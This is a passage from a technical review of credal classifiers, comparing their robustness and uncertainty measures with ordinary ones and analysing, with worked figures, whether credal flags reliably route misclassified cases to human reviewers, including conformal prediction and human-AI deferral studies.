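The robustness value ranks predictions by the ratio of the highest class probability, p₁, to the second highest, p₂. A prediction with 40% for the top class and 10% for each of six others has a ratio of 4, so it counts as more robust than one with 60% for the top class and 40% for the only other class, which has a ratio of 1.5. With only two classes, p₂ is 1 − p₁, so the ranking is the same as ranking by the top probability, and the robustness value only gives the old signal a new interpretation.

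Lassance and De Bock compared this measure with the contamination measure on generative forests, using data sets that mostly have continuous features. Their measure gave the better ranking on both data sets they plotted, and they report similar behaviour on the others. They note that local measures could beat global ones in the two 2025 papers, and suggest that the difference may be due to those papers' restriction to naive Bayes or to discrete features. The restriction to naive Bayes cannot fully explain it, because local robustness also beat the forests' top probability on 12 of 14 data sets in the March 2026 paper. Lassance and De Bock also warn that their measure can favour overconfident predictions, and recommend calibrating the classifier first.

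De Bock co-wrote all these robustness papers, including the land-cover study by Li and colleagues, so the disagreement is not between rival groups. It suggests that the benefit of perturbing a forest's internal weights depends heavily on the data.

### Neural networks with credal outputs

Neural networks can produce a credal set in several ways. The credal wrapper gives a range of probabilities for each class. Credal ensembling keeps the distributions of several trained networks and all mixtures of them. Credal Bayesian deep learning trains a group of Bayesian networks, each with a different prior over its weights. It is the most similar of these methods to the naive credal classifier, because both derive their credal sets from a set of priors.

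*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods with ordinary ones on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All the methods used the same type of network, and the credal wrapper reused the ordinary ensemble's ten trained networks. For most methods, Hofman and colleagues rejected the images with the highest total uncertainty first and averaged the area under the accuracy–rejection curve over three runs.

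A single ordinary network was "highly competitive". Some methods beat it, but these included both credal sets and ordinary distributions over predictions. Hofman and colleagues conclude that how one builds the ensemble matters more for this task than whether one represents its disagreement as a set. This comparison includes the plain-probability baseline that many credal experiments lack, and it gives little reason to expect a credal network to be better than an ordinary one at finding its own errors.

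Wang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since credal and ordinary scores performed almost equally well, even on tissue images from new medical centres. They explain that different scores often reject nearly the same images, and that all of them rely on the same network's predictions for the images that remain. There is also little room for improvement when that network is already very accurate. So these results show no clear advantage comparable to the one local robustness had with corrupted training data.

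*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports a more favourable result, with better selective classification in its medical experiment. Its method trains each network under a different assumption about how far future data will depart from the training data, so the credal set reflects disagreement about the size of a possible shift. However, this training also changes the predictions, so the gain may not come from a better ranking of instances by uncertainty.

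Some experiments measure error detection directly, as the chance that a random misclassified image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random correctly classified one. Guessing would give 50%. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) builds credal sets from conformal prediction, a method that returns sets of classes designed to contain the true class at a chosen rate. It scores the size of each credal set with the generalised Hartley measure, which reached 91.6% on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and 83.3% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes).

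The formula for the score matters more when there are many classes. On CIFAR-10, the four credal scores in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* ranged from 90.8% to 92.0%. On ImageNetV2, which has 1,000 classes, they ranged from 72.8% to 83.3% with one of the networks. A poor formula can therefore lower the result by about ten points, even with the same credal sets.

### Recognising foreign images

Many papers on credal networks emphasise a different test, in which the network must recognise that an image comes from a source it has never seen. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes credal deep ensembles, whose networks output an interval of probabilities for each class. These ensembles were better than ordinary ones at recognising such images and performed about as well on familiar data.

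A method can do well on this test and still be poor at finding errors. Suppose several networks have learned to distinguish cats from dogs. They may all confidently call a fox a dog but disagree about a blurred photograph of a cat, so uncertainty can be low for a foreign image and high for a familiar one. A method that reliably recognised foxes would still not identify which cats the networks mistake for dogs.

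*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) cites a related criticism that Bayesian and ensemble methods measure uncertainty about an image's label rather than about where the image came from. Its own credal sets widen when the network's representation of an image differs from those of the training images, and they gave the best results in its tests on images from other sources.

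The choice of test can matter a lot. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, the single network was hard to beat at rejecting its own errors, but it did clearly worse than an ordinary ensemble and one of the credal methods at detecting images of textures and plants from outside ImageNet.

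## Is the flag reliable enough to send cases to people automatically?

The flag is a reasonable way to choose cases for review, but it doesn't reliably show which cases can go without it. In Corani and Zaffalon's benchmark experiment, naive Bayes was wrong on about half of the flagged cases, but those cases accounted for only about 23% of its errors. If a hospital sent every flagged case to a doctor who made no mistakes and acted on the classifier's answers for the rest, more than three quarters of the original errors would remain.

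### The proposal

Mattei and colleagues write that people typically use credal classifiers for preprocessing. The credal classifier separates easy cases from hard ones. The easy cases keep the precise classifier's answer, and the hard ones go to a method that needs more resources. Corani and colleagues give the example of a factory that sorts surface defects by type. If the classifier returns two types, the factory could use a machine that repairs either, or ask someone to inspect the part if no such machine exists. Corani and Zaffalon have medical diagnosis in mind, where they want reliable predictions for every patient, not only on average.

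Sending flagged cases to people automatically works only if three conditions hold. The precise classifier must often be wrong on flagged cases, or the reviews are wasted. It must rarely be wrong on unflagged cases, because nobody will check them. The reviewers must also do better than the classifier on the cases they receive. The accuracy drop is evidence only for the first condition.

### Errors caught and errors missed

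Suppose that a credal classifier flags a fraction f of all cases, and that the precise classifier is wrong on a fraction m₁ of the flagged cases and m₀ of the unflagged ones. The share of errors caught is then

f × m₁ / (f × m₁ + (1 − f) × m₀).

With the benchmark averages, f is 0.089, m₁ is 0.516 and m₀ is 0.168. Out of 1,000 cases, the credal classifier flags 89, and naive Bayes gets about 46 of these wrong. Naive Bayes also gets about 153 of the 911 unflagged cases wrong, so the flag catches about 46 of 199 errors, or 23%.

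These counts are approximate because they combine averages over 18 data sets of very different difficulty. For example, they imply 199 errors per 1,000 cases, whereas the reported average accuracy of 80.5% implies 195. Calculating the share for each data set and then averaging gives 22%, so the approximation has little effect here.

The next table gives the figures per 1,000 cases for several experiments. The last column assumes that a person reviews every flagged case and gets 90% of them right.

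| Experiment | Flagged | Errors on flagged | Errors on unflagged | Share of errors caught | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, average of 18 data sets | 89 | 46 | 153 | 23% | 162 |
| The same, cautious about missing values | 670 | 173 | 26 | 87% | 93 |
| glass | 479 | 222 | 102 | 69% | 150 |
| segment | 107 | 51 | 39 | 56% | 50 |
| spambase | 5 | 3 | 105 | 3% | 106 |
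| waveform | 10 | 5 | 182 | 3% | 183 |
| Texture images | 50 | 22 | 57 | 28% | 62 |
| Hidden Markov model, Dante | 48 | 17 | 44 | 28% | 48 |

The Dante row uses the exact counts from De Cooman and colleagues, with 131 of the 468 errors on the 374 flagged characters.

The share of errors that the classifier flags ranges from 3% to 69% across the benchmark data sets, with a median of 21%. It exceeds half only on glass and segment, and on glass the classifier flags almost half of all cases. Segment provides the strongest evidence for the method, since a reviewer who looked at the flagged cases, about one in nine, would see more than half of the errors.

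The flag can miss most errors even when the accuracy drop is large. On Spambase the drop is 58 points, the second largest of the 18, but the credal classifier flags only five cases in 1,000, so about 105 of 109 errors go through without a warning. **The share of errors caught depends at least as much on how many cases the classifier flags as on how often naive Bayes is wrong on those cases.** With 89 flags and 199 errors, the share could not exceed 45% even if naive Bayes were wrong on every flagged case. On waveform the limit is about 5%.

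The cautious treatment of missing values raises the share to about 87%, but mostly because it flags two thirds of all cases.

Setting the flagged cases aside also does little to make the remaining answers more reliable. On average across the benchmark, it lowers the error rate of naive Bayes from about 20% to 17%. The error rate on unflagged cases is below 5% on only three of the 18 data sets (monks3, segment and splice), and it is above 40% on yeast. Whether unflagged answers are safe to act on therefore depends mainly on the precise classifier and the difficulty of the task, so the error rate on unflagged cases has to be measured for each application.

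### What an imperfect reviewer adds

On the benchmark average, a perfect reviewer of the 89 flagged cases would leave 153 errors. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would make about nine mistakes on those cases and leave about 162. If the same reviewer checked 89 cases chosen at random, about 190 errors would remain. Reviewing the flagged cases therefore removes 37 errors instead of nine, about four times as many for the same number of reviews. Random selection is easier to beat, though, than choosing the 89 cases by naive Bayes's own probability.

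The choice of cases matters even more for the Dante text. The precise model is right on 94% of all characters, so a reviewer with 90% accuracy would do worse than the model on a typical character. If this person reviewed 374 random characters, total errors would rise from 468 to about 483. If they instead reviewed the 374 flagged characters, where the model is right only 65% of the time, total errors would fall from 468 to about 374.

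These calculations assume that the reviewer is as accurate on flagged cases as on others. If the reviewer's accuracy on flagged cases is only 60%, the benchmark total falls only from 199 to about 189. The total on the Dante text rises to about 487, so it would be better not to involve the reviewer there.

### When sending a case to a person pays

The decision depends on the error rates of both the classifier and the person, and on what a review costs. Let m be the classifier's probability of being wrong on a case, h the person's probability of being wrong on it, L the loss from an error and c the cost of a review. Acting on the classifier's answer has an expected loss of m × L. Sending the case to a person costs c + h × L. Deferral pays if

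m − h > c / L.

A person must therefore be more accurate than the classifier by enough to cover the cost of the review. On the benchmark average, the classifier gets 51.6% of flagged cases wrong, so a reviewer who is 90% accurate everywhere is better by about 42 percentage points on flagged cases, and by about 7 points on unflagged ones. If a review costs $100 and an error costs $1,000, the reviewer must be better by more than 10 points, so it pays to review only the flagged cases. At the same error cost, it pays to review everything if a review costs less than about $68, and nothing if it costs more than about $416.

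The flag thus divides the work correctly only when a review costs between 7% and 42% of the loss from an error, given the accuracies assumed here. If the reviewer is 60% accurate on flagged cases and 90% accurate on the others, the range shrinks to between 7% and 12%. For the Dante text and a reviewer who is 90% accurate on all characters, the range is 0 to 25%. It starts at 0 because that reviewer should never check an unflagged character.

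The rule also gives all errors equal weight. Suppose the credal classifier puts a patient's probability of cancer between 8% and 12%, and so returns "healthy" without a flag. If missing a cancer is 50 times as harmful as a review, the expected loss from acting on that answer at a 10% probability is five times the loss from a review. A reliable doctor should therefore see this patient despite the missing flag.

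### A workload that nobody chooses

A clinic usually knows how many cases its doctors can review, but it can't set the credal classifier to flag that many for a given s, because the number of flags depends on the data and the credal set. With s = 1 in the benchmark experiment, the classifier flagged five cases per 1,000 on spambase and 479 per 1,000 on glass.

De Cooman and colleagues say that s expresses the degree of caution, so a clinic with time to spare could raise it to flag more cases, though it would need to find the right value by trial. The extra flags would go to the cases whose ranking is easiest to overturn with imaginary data, which are not necessarily the ones most likely to be wrong. Graded scores avoid the workload problem because they rank all the cases.

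The flag rate also falls as the training set grows, and the share of errors caught can fall with it. In the earlier example of a classifier that uses only exactly matching training cases, suppose the more likely class has a true frequency of 90%. With three matching cases, the flagged instances contain about 40% of the precise classifier's errors. With 11, they contain about 0.5%, even though the error rate falls only from 12.2% to 10.0%.

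The number of staff needed to review flagged cases can fall as the training set grows. In the texture experiment, the credal classifier flagged 79% of images when trained on the smallest data set and 5% when trained on the full one. A hospital that retrained its classifier every year with more data would see fewer cases sent to its doctors, and could easily mistake this for a similar fall in errors.

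### Putting a limit on unflagged errors

Conformal prediction directly limits how often errors go unflagged, which credal classifiers do not. It uses a separate calibration set of cases with known classes to set a threshold, so that the returned sets contain the true class for at least a fraction 1 − α of new cases, where the user picks α. An error goes unflagged when the set contains only the classifier's top class and that class is wrong. The set then misses the true class, so this happens in at most a fraction α of all cases, on average. If the classifier's overall error rate is m, at most a fraction α/m of its errors can therefore go unflagged.

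In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), the classifier's top class was right for 83.3% of photographs of common objects, and the conformal sets contained the true class for 94.1%. The top class was wrong for 16.7% of the photographs and the set missed the true class for only 5.9%, so at least 65% of the errors must have come with sets of several classes. The same calculation gives at least 75% for emotions in online comments and 80% for types of named things in sentences from Wikipedia.

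*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, a 2026 evaluation of models for cancer analysis, reports that conformal sets contained the correct label for 79.7% of the samples that the model misclassified across four tasks, and proposes leaving the final decision in such cases to a human reviewer. This is far above the 23% for credal flags on the benchmark data, but a fair comparison also requires the number of cases each method sends for review. A method can always catch more errors by returning several classes more often, and the 79.7% does not account for the correct predictions that a person would also have to check.

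The conformal guarantee holds only on average over all cases, and Cresswell and colleagues warn that it may not hold within a group, such as the cases with large prediction sets. It also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, so it can fail at a hospital with different scanners or patients.

Even checking a low error rate takes a lot of data. It takes 59 test cases without an error to conclude with 95% confidence that a system's true error rate is below 5%, and 299 to conclude that it is below 1%. When the limit applies to severe cases, only severe cases count, and there may be few of them. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a conformal method for clinical images that tests whether the evidence supports a claim about severe errors. The method certified an overall limit of 5% in two of three settings and a limit of 1% in none. After a correction for testing several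 claims at once, the 1% limit would have required more severe cases than were available, even with no errors. The same sample size requirements apply to a hospital that wants to leave unflagged cases to a credal classifier.

### Do people do better on the cases that machines find hard?

People also tend to find these cases hard. Cresswell and colleagues recruited 450 members of the public for their main experiment, which used the same three tasks. Participants worked without help, with the classifier's three most likely classes, or with a conformal set. Those without help were less accurate on examples where the classifier's conformal set was larger, and all groups took longer on these examples. So both the person's error rate h and the cost c of a review are likely to be higher than average on flagged cases.

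This does not rule out deferral, because the classifier also makes more errors on these cases, and the decision depends on the difference between its error rate and people's. But people are not always more accurate. On the comments, participants with conformal sets chose the right emotion 59.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the classifier alone. The classifier alone also did better on the Wikipedia sentences. On the photographs, people did better than the classifier even without help, although they saw each picture for only 0.22 seconds.

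These are averages over all examples, so people might do better on examples with several classes. The participants were not specialists, and a radiologist may have a larger advantage over a classifier in reading X-rays than a member of the public has in labelling emotions. Someone who plans to use flags for X-rays would have to measure radiologists' accuracy on flagged X-rays.

### Does a short list of classes help the reviewer?

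A credal classifier can give people its list of possible classes along with the flag. Trials with conformal sets are the closest evidence on whether this helps. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, people who saw conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people without help. They also did better than people who always saw three classes, although both kinds of list contained the true class about equally often.

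However, the sets helped most when they contained a single class. An automatic system would act on that class itself, without showing the case to a person. The average gain in the trial therefore probably overstates how much a list would help someone who receives only cases with several classes. Conformal sets also helped much less when Cresswell and colleagues replaced the image classifier with one that was right only 61.1% of the time. For some objects that even the better classifier recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people with sets tended to do worse than people without them.

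*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) tested harder conditions with 599 participants, who each labelled 16 images. On easy images, people were no more accurate with conformal sets than with the classifier's top class or its ten most likely classes. On hard images of a familiar kind, people with conformal sets were right 74% of the time when the sets were small, but only 53% when they were large. When these participants mislabelled a familiar image, the set contained the right label 60% of the time.

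Some images were distorted in ways that also made them harder for people. On the hard distorted images with smaller conformal sets, averaging about 30 labels, people were 45% accurate when shown the set and 24% accurate without help. On those with larger sets, averaging about 91 labels, they were 51% accurate with the set and 52% without help, and showing only the top class lowered accuracy to 41%. It may be better to send cases with such large sets to a person without any suggestion, which a system can do just as easily.

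The result also depends on whether people may choose a category outside the list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), 2,751 people sorted images into 16 categories. They were more accurate when they had to choose from the list than when they could pick a category outside it. Except on very easy images, they also did better with shorter lists that still contained the right category.

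Restricting reviewers to the returned classes is riskier with credal sets, which have no guaranteed rate of containing the true class. On the letter data set, 42.3% of the returned sets omit the true letter, so a reviewer who had to choose from them could be right at most 57.7% of the time. For the Dante text, the limit is 93.6%. When there are only two classes, a flagged case always comes with both, so the list adds nothing to the warning. This applies to eight of the 18 benchmark data sets and to many medical questions.

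In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study how restricting people to a list of answers may cause someone who would have answered correctly alone to fail, because the right answer is not on the list. They designed a method that keeps the frequency of such harm below a level the user chooses, and tested it on human answers from two earlier studies. They found that the settings with the highest average accuracy are not the ones with the least harm.

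A list can also contain the right class and still mislead. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts gave each image. The conformal sets reliably included the true class but often added classes that the experts considered unlikely. Credal classifiers can have the same fault when an extreme prior keeps a class with few training cases in the output. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that there is no single best way for a person to use a prediction set, because the set doesn't show how probable each class is. A doctor who receives "influenza or pneumonia" cannot tell whether the classifier gave the two equal probabilities or gave one a much higher probability.

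### Learning when to defer

A credal flag depends only on the classifier's training data and its set of priors, so it doesn't account for the error rate of the people who will receive the case, which the deferral rule requires. Suppose, for example, that the classifier is wrong on 50 of 100 blurred images and a doctor would be wrong on 45 of them. On 100 sharp images of an unusual condition, the classifier is wrong on 30 and the doctor on 5. A credal classifier might well flag the blurred images, where two classes are nearly tied, and return a single class for the sharp ones. Sending the doctor the blurred images would then prevent 5 errors, compared with 25 for the sharp ones.

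Learning to defer addresses this by using records of human performance to allocate cases between a model and experts (*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, 2025). To apply the deferral rule, the system has to estimate both m and h from the features of a case, and send the case to the expert when the difference exceeds c/L. Researchers have extended the approach to several experts, so that the system can also decide who should receive a case (*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, 2025).

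This requires human answers for many cases whose true class is known, including cases on which the classifier is confident. A clinic that records its doctors' answers only for flagged cases cannot discover that the doctors do better than the classifier on some unflagged cases. The estimates may also go out of date when the staff change. A credal flag needs none of these records, which is an advantage for a new system. A clinic could start with the flag and collect the records by also sending its doctors a random sample of unflagged cases. That sample would also let it estimate the classifier's error rate on unflagged cases.

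Tests of such systems do not always involve people under realistic conditions. Cresswell and colleagues point out that one 2023 study of conformal sets simulated its experts with algorithms. Another, from 2022, included a learned rule for deferral, but the experimenters hand-picked images to highlight cases where the classifier's top class was wrong or its sets were small.

A larger experiment suggests that tuning a system to people's actual results can make their involvement useful even when the machine alone outperforms them. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a wildfire. At each step, an AI system rated the possible actions, and the player could choose only from those rated close to the best. A single setting determined how close an action had to be, ranging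 from the AI system making every decision to the player choosing freely.

People who chose from the narrowed list scored about 30% higher than people without help and more than 2% higher than the AI system playing alone. Straitouri and colleagues also designed an algorithm that searches for the best setting by observing how people score under different ones. They point out that a person may have information the system lacks, such as a doctor's impression from talking to a patient.

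The game involved a series of decisions, and the player took part in all of them, so it did not test sending only selected cases to a person. It does show that comparing average accuracies is not enough to decide whether to involve people. A reviewer who is worse than the classifier overall can still improve the result if the system leaves them the right choices, and finding those choices required data on how people performed.
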